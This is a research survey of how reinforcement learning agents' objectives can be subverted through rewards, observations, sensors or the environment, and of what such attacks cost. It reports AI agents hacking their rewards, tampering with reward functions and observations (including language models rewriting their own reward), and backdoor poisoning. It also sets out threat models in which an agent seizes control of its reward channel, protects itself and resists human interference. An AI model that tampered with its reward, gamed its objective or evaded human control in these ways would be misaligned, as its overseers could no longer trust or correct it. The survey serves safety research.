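# What it costs to subvert an AI system's objective through its rewards, observations, sensors or physical surroundings

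## Where an objective can be altered, and what counts as cost

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by having it try out actions and adjust its behaviour to raise a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, robots and language models. The agent receives only the reward and data about its surroundings, not the task itself, and its designers hope that behaviour which earns a high reward also gets the task done. This can fail if somebody, or the agent itself, interferes with the data, the reward or the surroundings. The effort required depends on where the interference happens. A reward taken from a physical measurement, such as a weight or a temperature, seems harder to fake than one that a program or a person hands out.

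*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a cleaning robot to illustrate several ways an objective can go wrong. Suppose such a robot has a camera, a program counts the patches of dirt in each image, and the reward rises as the count falls.

### The loop and its four channels

At the start of each round, the room is in some state *s*, such as dirt in the corner and the robot beside the sofa. The camera turns the state into an observation *o*, here an image. The robot's policy, the rule it has learned for choosing what to do, maps the observation to an action *a*, such as driving left with the vacuum on. The robot then receives a reward *r*, the room moves to its next state, and the next round begins. Theorists call this loop a partially observable Markov decision process. It is "partially observable" because the agent has access only to *o*, not to *s*.

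Interference can enter the loop through four channels. Someone with access to the robot's memory can overwrite the reward value. Someone who controls the software between the camera and the policy can alter the observation by rewriting the image so that a dirty corner looks clean. A person with a bright lamp can dazzle the camera, so that the sensor itself produces a false reading that all the software after it treats as true. Or a person can change the physical world by sweeping the dirt under a rug, in which case the camera accurately records the altered room.

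Covering the camera lens is an intermediate case between changing the sensor reading and changing the physical world. A piece of tape is an object in the room, but it leaves the floor as it was and acts only through the camera. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) faced the same difficulty in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, where their toy world contains fake observations that behave like pictures taped to the agent's lens. A picture held up in front of the camera is harder to classify, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask whether the observation still tracks the features that matter to the task, in this case the dirt.

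The awkward case has come up in training. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of unexpected machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell an experiment in which people watched video clips and judged whether a simulated robotic claw was grasping an object. The robot learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The camera worked properly, and the experimenters solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes attacks on observations and attacks on the environment as difficult to distinguish in general. The difference still matters for cost, because an attacker must reach the camera to put tape on it but may only need to enter the room to put up a poster.

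*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives exact definitions of four types of attack. In each round, an attacker can intervene whenever information passes between the environment and the agent, which the paper calls the victim. A state attack replaces the state *s* with another, and the observation, reward and next state then follow from the replacement. An observation attack replaces the observation *o*, which influences the action the victim chooses. A reward attack replaces the numerical reward the victim receives. An action attack makes the environment receive a different action from the one the victim chose. This comparison excludes action attacks because they override the victim's actions without altering its objective.

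| Channel | Cleaning robot | Attack type in McMahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward value | Overwrite the stored score | Reward attack |
| Observation | Rewrite the image data | Observation attack |
| Sensor reading | Dazzle the camera | Observation attack |
| Physical world | Sweep dirt under the rug | State attack |

The match is inexact in two ways. First, the formal model puts a single object between the world and the policy, so it treats dazzling a camera and hacking a cable alike, although dazzling takes a lamp and hacking takes a break-in. Second, an attack on the physical world can do more than change its state once. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes attacks on the environment's dynamics, which determine how the world responds to an action. Such an attack might change the road surface under a self-driving car, or shift a robot's mass so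 that it loses its balance. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) formalizes the division by treating disturbed observations as a change to the function that produces observations, and disturbed states or actions as a change to the function that produces the next state.

Studies also differ on whether a false observation corrupts the reward. In the model of McMahan and colleagues, the reward depends on the true state and the action, so a false image leaves it correct. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier observation attacks in the same way. The cleaning robot's score, however, comes from the image, so a false image makes the score wrong too. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues likewise assume that the victim works out its reward from its own history of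 actions and observations, so an attacker who controls the observations can also manipulate the reward. A cost measured under one arrangement does not carry over to the other.

### Outside attackers and agents that tamper

The person with the lamp is an outside attacker, meaning any person or program other than the agent that alters a channel to change the agent's behaviour. The agent can also alter a channel to raise its own score. Amodei and colleagues point out that even an abstract reward, like the score in a board game, must have a physical source, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with a wide enough range of actions could in principle tamper with that source and assign itself a high reward "by fiat".

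Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering, meaning that the agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. They distinguish tampering with the reward function (rewriting the dirt-counting program or corrupting the feedback that trains it) from tampering with the function's input (blocking the camera's view). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, at a rate below 1% in environments they had not trained on. According to the review, however, such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

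For an outside attacker, the cost is that of gaining access to the system. The agent already has access, so its cost is mostly what it gives up by tampering. A cleaning robot scored on the dirt its camera sees can get a perfect score by shutting the camera off, but then it can't find its charger. Everitt and colleagues note that this loss deters the agent only if the agent and the reward function use the same observations. If a separate ceiling camera does the scoring, the robot can cover that camera without losing any information.

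Tampering differs from exploiting a flawed reward without altering it. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that may make messes to clean up if it is rewarded for cleaning them. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. In both cases the reward is calculated as the builders intended, but they chose the wrong thing to measure.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a small numerical example in which a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Under the true reward, the attic is worth 1 and the other two rooms together are worth 2. Under a simplified proxy reward, only the attic counts, and it is still worth 1, so a robot that follows the proxy picks the attic. In this setting, a proxy is open to hacking exactly when there are two sets of rooms that it and the true reward rank in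 opposite orders, so guarding the score against intruders would not help.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on both kinds of failure in small grid puzzles. They recorded the score that the model observed and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed score of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, a gap consistent with tampering with observations. Boat Race rewards the agent for crossing arrow tiles, which the agent can exploit without tampering with anything. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow and got a hidden score of 12.66, while a model that completed laps scored 48.42. The prompts did not state the goal, so confusion may explain some of the shortfall. When Çağatan and Zhao told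 a weaker model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half the score of the model that completed laps without being told to.

The border between tampering and exploiting is not sharp. Everitt and colleagues regard tampering with the input as a special kind of gaming, since the reward function is intact and only its input is corrupted. They add that tampering with the reward function can't be identified from the mathematics of the loop alone, because someone has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and how the agent may properly affect it. Dharna and colleagues draw a slightly different line, between a flawed reward and an environment with too few constraints, and call it "necessarily fuzzy". Their distinction still helps in choosing a repair, since a flawed reward usually calls for a new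 reward, and a loose environment calls for bug fixes or explicit limits.

### When a change takes effect

A robot's reward shapes its policy during training. Once training ends, the policy takes in an image and returns an action without using the reward. An attacker who overwrites the reward of a trained robot therefore leaves its behaviour unchanged, whereas an attacker who alters the image can change the next action. The same holds in the model of McMahan and colleagues, where the victim follows a fixed policy and a reward attack lowers its total reward without changing its choices. An attacker who wants the agent to adopt a particular behaviour, called a target policy, can use the reward channel only while the agent is still learning.

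*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that false observations can badly damage a deployed policy's performance without changing the policy itself. Poisoning instead alters what a system learns from, so that it learns something else. An attacker can poison the rewards, the observations or the training environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions backdoor attacks, in which the attacker hides a trigger in the system during training and activates it after deployment.

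The cost of an attack depends partly on how long the attacker must keep it up. An attacker who falsifies the images a system receives must continue for as long as the misbehaviour is meant to last, whereas one who poisons its training can stop once the system has learned the wrong behaviour, though that behaviour may fade. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened them. A robot that keeps learning while in use is open to both kinds of attack.

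### The units of cost

Mathematical studies mostly measure the size of the change. They set a budget for the attacker, such as a maximum distance between the true and false observations at each step, or a maximum number of points added to or taken from the reward. Others count the steps the attacker alters. *Security Matters* (2018) describes a strategically timed attack that targets only the critical decisions. Hardware studies may report the cost in money.

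The access and knowledge an attack requires also count as costs, as does the risk of detection. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates white-box from black-box attacks by how much the attacker needs to know about the system. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. McMahan and colleagues restrict the attacker to feasible manipulations, excluding any that are physically impossible or too conspicuous. Franzmeyer and colleagues treat the size of a change and the risk of detection as separate costs, and show that staying undetected weakens an attack. For an agent that tampers, the cost is the reward it forgoes, such as what it could have earned by cleaning in the time it took to reach the ceiling camera.

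Security engineers can combine different kinds of cost into a single score. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, assigns points for time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity, then adds them up. The relative weights come from evaluators' experience. For example, when an attacker is first working out an attack, needing more than a month of labour adds five points, as does needing experts in several distinct fields.

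The scheme also scores the effort of devising an attack separately from the effort of repeating it with someone else's script. Once the certifying body considers a technique established, the scheme stops counting the effort of developing it, so an attack's rated effort can fall even though the device hasn't changed. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes a similar tool for carmakers in the road-vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434, which rates the feasibility of an attack from high to very low as the effort rises.

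Channels may rank differently depending on which of these units is used. Overwriting the cleaning robot's score may change only one number, far less than dazzling its camera, which changes thousands of pixels. But overwriting the score requires a way into the robot's memory, while dazzling the camera may require only a lamp and a clear view.

Even within one kind of attack, the order of costs can change with the unit of measurement. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of every size they tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest, with 13 billion. The attack therefore required the same number of documents for both models, but a share of the training data about 22 times smaller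 for the larger one.

More power over a channel also does not always mean more damage. McMahan and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a ten-by-ten grid with patches of lava, where it scored 3 if nobody interfered. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored corners. False observations tricked the agent into the lava and lowered its score to −100, while action attacks lowered it to −160. State attacks seemed the most powerful, since they could put the agent directly into the lava, but they lowered its score only to 0 because the agent saw where it was and walked out. An agent that knew which corners were unmonitored could plan a route between them and keep its full score of 3. In general, though, finding a good defence becomes computationally hard once the attacker can falsify observations.

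## Formal models of an agent that interferes with its own reward

An agent that tampers with its own reward already has the access an outside attacker must gain. Theorists have therefore asked how much damage a false reward can do, and when an agent would get more reward from tampering than from doing its task.

### When the observed reward is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. Their model adds a corruption function to the usual reinforcement learning loop. In each state, this function turns the true reward, which reflects what the designers intended, into the observed reward that the robot receives. In the shower, it turns every true reward into 1, the maximum. Where the sensor works, it leaves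 the reward unchanged. The same function covers software bugs, faulty sensors, badly written rewards and deliberate tampering, so the results hold whatever the cause. REALab, a platform for studying tampering in simulation, builds on this model.

The paper measures failure by regret, which is the true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. If nothing limits the corruption, so that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The robot then has as much reason to suspect that the reward for baking cakes is false as it has to suspect the shower reward.

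Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues then make the problem much easier. Designers can guarantee that some states are safe, meaning their rewards are correct. At most *q* of the other states are corrupt. The robot can travel between any two states and stay wherever it likes. High rewards are also common, with at least half of the states outside the safe set having a true reward above 1/2, at least a third having one above 2/3, and so on. Even so, if *q* is 2 or more, some sets of possible worlds meet all these conditions and give a standard learner an average regret that approaches 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

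An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence, and maximises its estimate of the true reward, does just as badly in these worlds. It can't learn which states are corrupt, so it settles on the observed value that seems the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may display that value. The theorem assumes that once the agent has visited every state, its beliefs favour one over all the others. It proves only that such worlds exist, not that they are common.

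In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict the reward it reads in the shower. Such a contradiction becomes possible if the robot can also learn about a state from other states. Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. From each state the robot can read the rewards of both, and both times it reads 0 for the first and 1 for the second. If that reading were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so it must be true. A standard learner reads only the reward of the state it is in, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, but not both, so it can rule out only the case where the true rewards are 1 and 0.

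The general theorem requires that the robot can learn each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2*q* states, enough for a majority vote to outweigh the corrupt ones. If the robot can also travel between all the states, the average regret of the agent that treats rewards as evidence falls to zero over time. A human in the kitchen can supply this kind of data by telling the robot what showering is worth, and so can stories, which can describe any situation wherever the robot is. Watching a person act helps less, because the robot sees only what the person does in the current state. The proof also assumes that corruption depends on where the robot is, as with a faulty sensor, so it would fail for a supervisor who is wrong about showers in every room.

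Where such data are lacking, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding randomness. Their quantilising agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward above a threshold, and picks one at random. Under the easy conditions, with 0.1% of states corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06. In their simulation, on a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt, the standard Q-learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765, though its true reward varied widely between runs.

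### Faking the input and rewriting the function

The corrupt-reward model takes a false reward as given. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) had already described how an agent might produce one. The paper's "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent. With each action, the agent sends the box a program that rewrites the next observation before the agent receives it. The box stands for any shortcut that gives an agent control of its own inputs.

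*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares the delusion box to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. Researchers call the machine equivalent wireheading, which *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines as manipulating the measurement process itself.

Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents and argued, partly informally, that three of them would use a box that lets them alter their own inputs. An agent that seeks reward sets its reward to the maximum. An agent with a goal defined by its observations feeds itself the observations that count as success, and one that aims to predict its inputs makes them predictable. The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, would not keep using the box because it learns nothing about the world from data it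 has made up.

The delusion box is the origin of what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call tampering with the reward function's input. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. An agent can also tamper with the function itself, for example by designing a software update that replaces its reward program with one that always gives the maximum reward. Engineers can check for this second kind of tampering more easily, because they can run the reward program on any input and look at the score. The link between the world and that input is harder to test, because each test requires a situation to occur in the world.

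Their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld has a version for each kind. The agent pushes objects into a goal area, where the designers want diamonds but not rocks. To let the agent tamper with the function, they give it this reward at each step:

*R* = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *k* × (rocks in the goal area)

Both *d* and *k* can be +1 or −1. The designers intend *d* to be +1 and *k* to be −1, but the program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits a user in the grid, the user corrects both values. The grid also has a tile for each value, and the agent flips a value's sign by stepping on its tile. A standard agent gets the most reward by making both values +1 and collecting everything. One diamond and one rock in the goal area then give 2 points a step, whereas the intended reward for them is 0.

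In the version for input tampering, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like the pictures taped to a lens described earlier. It gets the highest reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse such cases in general. The diagrams show the agent's actions, its rewards and other variables as points, with an arrow wherever one can affect another. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Effects travel only along arrows, so the agent can have a reason to change a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that variable,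 to a reward.

In the gridworld, the agent's actions are meant to affect the reward by changing the positions of the objects. They can also affect it by changing the values *d* and *k*, so the agent may have a reason to tamper with those values.

A chain of arrows in the diagram shows only that the agent may have a reason to tamper, because an arrow shows that an effect is possible without giving its size. Without such a chain, the agent can't gain by tampering, whatever the sizes of the effects, but even with one the gain can still be zero. For example, a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state has the same diagram as any other, but an agent would gain nothing by rewriting it.

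Proving that an agent would gain more reward by tampering requires assumptions about the payoffs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives such a proof for an agent with an action that fixes all its future rewards at a high value. The proof assumes that this value is more than twice any reward the agent could earn legitimately, which implies that tampering yields more reward than any plan without it. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption, so the proof applies to a real system only if the reward from tampering there is that large relative to legitimate rewards.

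### Designs that remove the reason to tamper

Engineers could isolate or encrypt the reward process to make tampering harder. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't expect this to keep working as agents become more capable, so they look for designs in which tampering doesn't lead to reward.

One design, attributed to 2007 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, has the agent judge future plans by its current reward function. An agent that now values diamonds predicts where the objects will end up and scores the result with the current values of *d* and *k*, so flipping either value later would not raise the score. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a related result from 2016, that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function.

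The agent's reward function may still change later, and its actions will change with it. If the agent takes this into account when it plans, it has a reason to protect its present function, even from a correction. If it plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to protect the function or to change it. The table shows how the best version of each design behaves in the gridworld, including two designs that learn from the user.

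| Design | Behaviour in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | Makes both values +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, planning for later changes | Avoids the user and the value tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or alter the values, and gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
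| Counterfactual reward function | Works out what the user would have set, and gathers diamonds |

Judging plans by the current reward function works only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, the agent could win others' cooperation by changing its function and showing them the result. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on later versions of the function. If the agent plans for later changes to the function, the function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might change the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

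With direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's input as evidence about it, so corrupting the input would not change the intended function. But the designers have to specify how the input relates to the user's intentions, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

An agent with a counterfactual reward function estimates what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximizes that function. The agent needs a good causal model of how the user makes corrections, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

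Both learning designs still give the agent a reason to gather information, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that this could extend to forcefully interrogating the user. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, found that a learning process the agent can't influence has nearly the same causal structure in a separately developed theory, so the idea doesn't depend on one set of diagrams.

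An agent with a protected reward function can still fake the function's inputs. In principle, a reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations could prevent this. In the gridworld, it could give reward only if the agent took one step up, walked right and stopped. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who could write the function could usually program the policy directly.

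A more practical option is to base the reward on the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has stuck fake diamonds onto its view can still track where the real ones are. The agent must judge future beliefs by its current model of the world, or it could gain by changing the model. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. They do in the gridworld, where the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it.

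Michael Cohen, a researcher on advanced agents, disputes this solution in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He argues that it works only if designers give the agent a perfect model of the world, which nobody can write by hand. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues allow for a learned model, but then the design depends on whether the reward function can interpret what the agent has learned. Cohen also calls function tampering a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model. If the designers give such an agent its reward function, it doesn't need to model the function as something its actions could change.

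### Where cost enters

The causal diagrams don't show how difficult tampering is. An arrow from an action to the reward function looks the same whether the change takes one step or a thousand. In these models, the only downsides of tampering for an agent are the extra steps, the task reward it gives up, and the risk it runs.

Extra steps matter most in short episodes. Suppose an honest agent in the gridworld starts earning 1 point a step after 5 steps, while a tampering agent starts earning 2 points a step after 10. Their totals are equal at step 15, so the tampering agent earns more only if the episode lasts longer than that.

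Ring and Orseau worked out how much the lost task reward matters. Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to there being a delusion box, and let *r* be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects if it leaves the box alone. If the agent tries the box, it expects at least *P*, since a working box pays 1. If it doesn't, it expects at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that it would earn full reward in a world without a box. Trying the box is therefore better once

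*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that gets no reward from its task will use the box, at the latest, once it thinks the box is more than 50% likely to exist. If the task gives a reward of 0.9, that threshold rises to about 91%. A high task reward can delay tampering, but it prevents tampering only if it is the maximum possible.

An agent that seeks reward loses little information by tampering, because it can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its data unchanged. Agents that seek goals or predictions have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. This becomes dangerous in a second version of the model, where the world can alter or delete the agent's program. An agent that seeks goals may then look for a safe place before it replaces its observations, or do its task honestly if that is less risky. Once an agent that seeks reward has set its reward to the maximum,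 it can, under some conditions, behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The risk can deter tampering, but it can also give the agent a reason to protect itself, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to do so.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments on grid puzzles with agents whose reward has an upper limit, modelled on satiation. In the DoorKey puzzle, these agents succeeded in 2 of 80 runs when they could tamper with their reward, compared with 71 of 80 when they couldn't. A later test added a penalty of 0.01 for each press of the tampering control, which was below the threshold calculated from the best policy on a small grid. The agents then succeeded in 3 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without the control. The penalty was too small to outweigh the gain from tampering in these puzzles.

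### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on cheap experiments

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne assume, among other things, that an agent loses little by experimenting to find out what determines its reward. Cohen describes the setting in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the number, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

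The agent's experience is equally consistent with its reward coming from the number on the box or from whatever number reaches it through the camera. It could test this by, for example, putting a card with a "1" on it between the box and the camera. If its reward matches the card, the agent can get the most reward over the long run by controlling the camera and stopping anyone from interfering. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

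Cohen's essay sets out the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no large bias against the explanation that its reward is whatever reaches it.
4. An experiment to separate the two explanations is possible, and cheap according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
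6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one at a game it is possible to win.

Cohen defends the assumption of a cheap experiment by noting that only the cheapest one available matters, so a critic would have to show that no cheap experiment exists anywhere. Cohen's personal estimate, described as optimistic, is a 30% chance that the assumption fails for at least 30% of the advanced agents that incautious developers run, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. The assumption covers only the cost of the experiment. Keeping control of the camera against human opposition could cost far more, and the argument relies on assumptions 5 and 6 to address that.

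How much an agent gives up by experimenting also depends on how far ahead it plans. Ten steps without reward are half the steps considered by an agent that plans 20 steps ahead, but only 0.001% of those considered by one that plans a million ahead. Cohen accepts that short-sighted agents may be an exception, and that agents that have stopped learning are one, since they can't learn from an experiment. But Cohen expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term and keep learning.

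Some critics deny that agents trained on reward will try to maximise it, pointing out that people mostly don't chase hits of dopamine. Cohen answers that some tasks, such as quickly mastering one unfamiliar video game after another, require an agent to work out where reward comes from and pursue it. People are different, in Cohen's view, because they also have innate drives. This answer makes it plausible that a capable agent would consider the camera explanation, but it is less clear that the agent would act on it outside such tasks. A person can know that a drug would be pleasant and still not take it. The formal models can't settle the dispute, because most of them define the agent as a reward maximiser.

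Cohen concedes that the other assumptions can fail too. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably favour the simple explanation that reward comes from winning at chess. An agent that stays close to imitating people may not weigh experiments as the argument requires.

Cohen has also designed a system to avoid assumption 5. The agent and its human operator stay in a sealed box during each training episode, the agent plans only for rewards within that episode, and tripwires end the episode if anything threatens the seal. This could allow a proof that the agent can't interfere with its reward. But Cohen doubts that many developers would use such a box unless regulation required it, because it would be "a bit of an ordeal" to set up.

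## Simulations that disturb one channel at a time

In a simulation, researchers can keep a task and a learning algorithm fixed, disturb one channel and measure exactly how much the agent's score drops. They also already have access to the channel, and can falsify an observation or overwrite a reward with a line of code. Most of these experiments therefore measure how large a change has to be and how much damage it does, but not what an attacker would need to gain access in a real system.

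### Equal noise on different channels

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty simulated tasks, mostly in robotics, with software that can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment. The simulated robots have no physical sensors, so a false sensor reading and a false observation are the same thing.

Gu and colleagues compared three of these disturbances on HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to run. They trained the robot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each disturbance, they added random noise that averages zero, with a standard deviation (roughly, its typical size) of 0.1 or 0.15. They tested changes to the environment on other tasks and with other algorithms.

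| Disturbed part | Task and algorithm | Size of disturbance | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed state | HalfCheetah, PPO | Noise of 0.1 or 0.15 | Fell quickly as noise rose |
| Action | HalfCheetah, PPO | Noise of 0.1 or 0.15 | Fell quickly as noise rose |
| Observed reward | HalfCheetah, PPO | Noise of 0.1 or 0.15 during training | Possibly higher in later tests without noise |
| Environment | Ant (a four-legged robot), OMPO | Gravity between one and two times normal, with varying wind | Fell significantly |

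In the study, noise in the state or action did more harm when it appeared only after training, because the robot had never learned to cope with it. The study plots the scores as curves and does not report the losses as numbers. It runs each single-robot experiment with only three random seeds, and one caption lists the higher level of reward noise as both 0.15 and 0.5.

Even exact losses would not be enough to rank the channels, because noise of 0.1 is not equally large in each. HalfCheetah's actions run from −1 to 1, so 0.1 is 5% of their range. According to *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the average reward per step in HalfCheetah spans about 12 points, so 0.1 is less than 1% of that range. The state includes both joint angles and speeds, so the same noise can be large for one measurement and small for another.

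Noise that averages to zero is also a mild test of the reward channel. Over 10,000 steps, independent errors of 0.1 average out to about 0.001, so the robot can still learn which behaviour earns the most reward, but a false state can change its next action. Reward noise can still lower the score, as it did in a version of HalfCheetah where two agents each control part of the body. Noise in the states or actions also lowered the score there.

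An attacker would choose the changes rather than make them at random. On the Ant task, Gu and colleagues had a language model read the current state and reward and supply a false state. The robot's score dropped further than under random noise from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8. It also dropped further when the language model intervened every 100 steps than every 500.

### Poisoning states and rewards in one framework

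*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) studied an attacker who intercepts the agent's record of its states, actions and rewards after each round of training and alters one of the three before the agent learns from it. By then the agent has already acted, so false states affect only what it learns. In a system that recommends products, for example, faking a click would poison the reward, while raising a teenager's listed age would poison the state.

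The attacker can poison only a limited number of rounds, and the total change within each round is also limited. It attacks the rounds in which a change of the permitted size would alter the agent's policy most. Sun and colleagues tested this on four learning algorithms and five tasks. In almost all cases, choosing the rounds this way did more damage than choosing them at random. Random changes to the reward often did little and sometimes helped the agent.

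States, actions and rewards have different scales, so the study measures the size of a change differently for each. In a round of 100 steps, shifting the state by 1 at every step uses 10 units of budget under the published formulas, while shifting the reward by 1 at every step uses only 1 unit. Because the same budget allows different amounts of change in each channel, readers can't tell from the study's graphs of damage which channel is easier to poison.

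Sun and colleagues also let the attacker pick the most vulnerable of the record's three parts in each round. This did significantly more damage than attacking the same part throughout. The most vulnerable part therefore seems to have changed during training, at least under the budgets they chose, so a fixed ranking of channels might not hold even within a single task.

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* later repeated the reward version of this attack. In Swimmer, where a robot learns to swim, the attack cut the agent's average score per episode from 30.07 points to 25.49, a loss of 15%. A new attack under the same limits cut it to 14.75, a loss of 51%, and took 136 seconds to compute, compared with 7,050 for the older one.

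### How many rewards an attacker has to change

That attack dates from 2022, and a related one from 2023. These results are earlier, but they measure the amount of interference more precisely than the noise experiments do. In both, the attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works.

The 2022 attack lowers the reward whenever the agent takes certain actions, which the attacker can pick at random. The agent learns to avoid those actions, including some it needs to do the task well. Once it does, the attacker rarely has to intervene. The table shows the effect on two common learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, in Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop. Each score is for the best policy the agent learned, averaged over ten runs.

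| Largest share of training steps altered | Score with SAC | Score with TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,496 | 3,502 |
| 0.1% | 3,463 | 3,443 |
| 0.5% | 3,335 | 2,845 |
| 1% | 2,220 | 159 |
| 2% | 55 | 23 |

Altering 2% of the steps cut the score by about 98% with SAC and 99% with TD3. The attacker has to choose those steps well, since altering 2% at random still left scores of 3,492 with SAC and 3,021 with TD3. Reversing the sign of the rewards works only if the attacker alters every step, and with a limit of 1% of the steps it left scores of 3,521 and 3,157. The attack that chooses its steps well also fails in some cases, such as a simulated moon landing with one of the learning algorithms.

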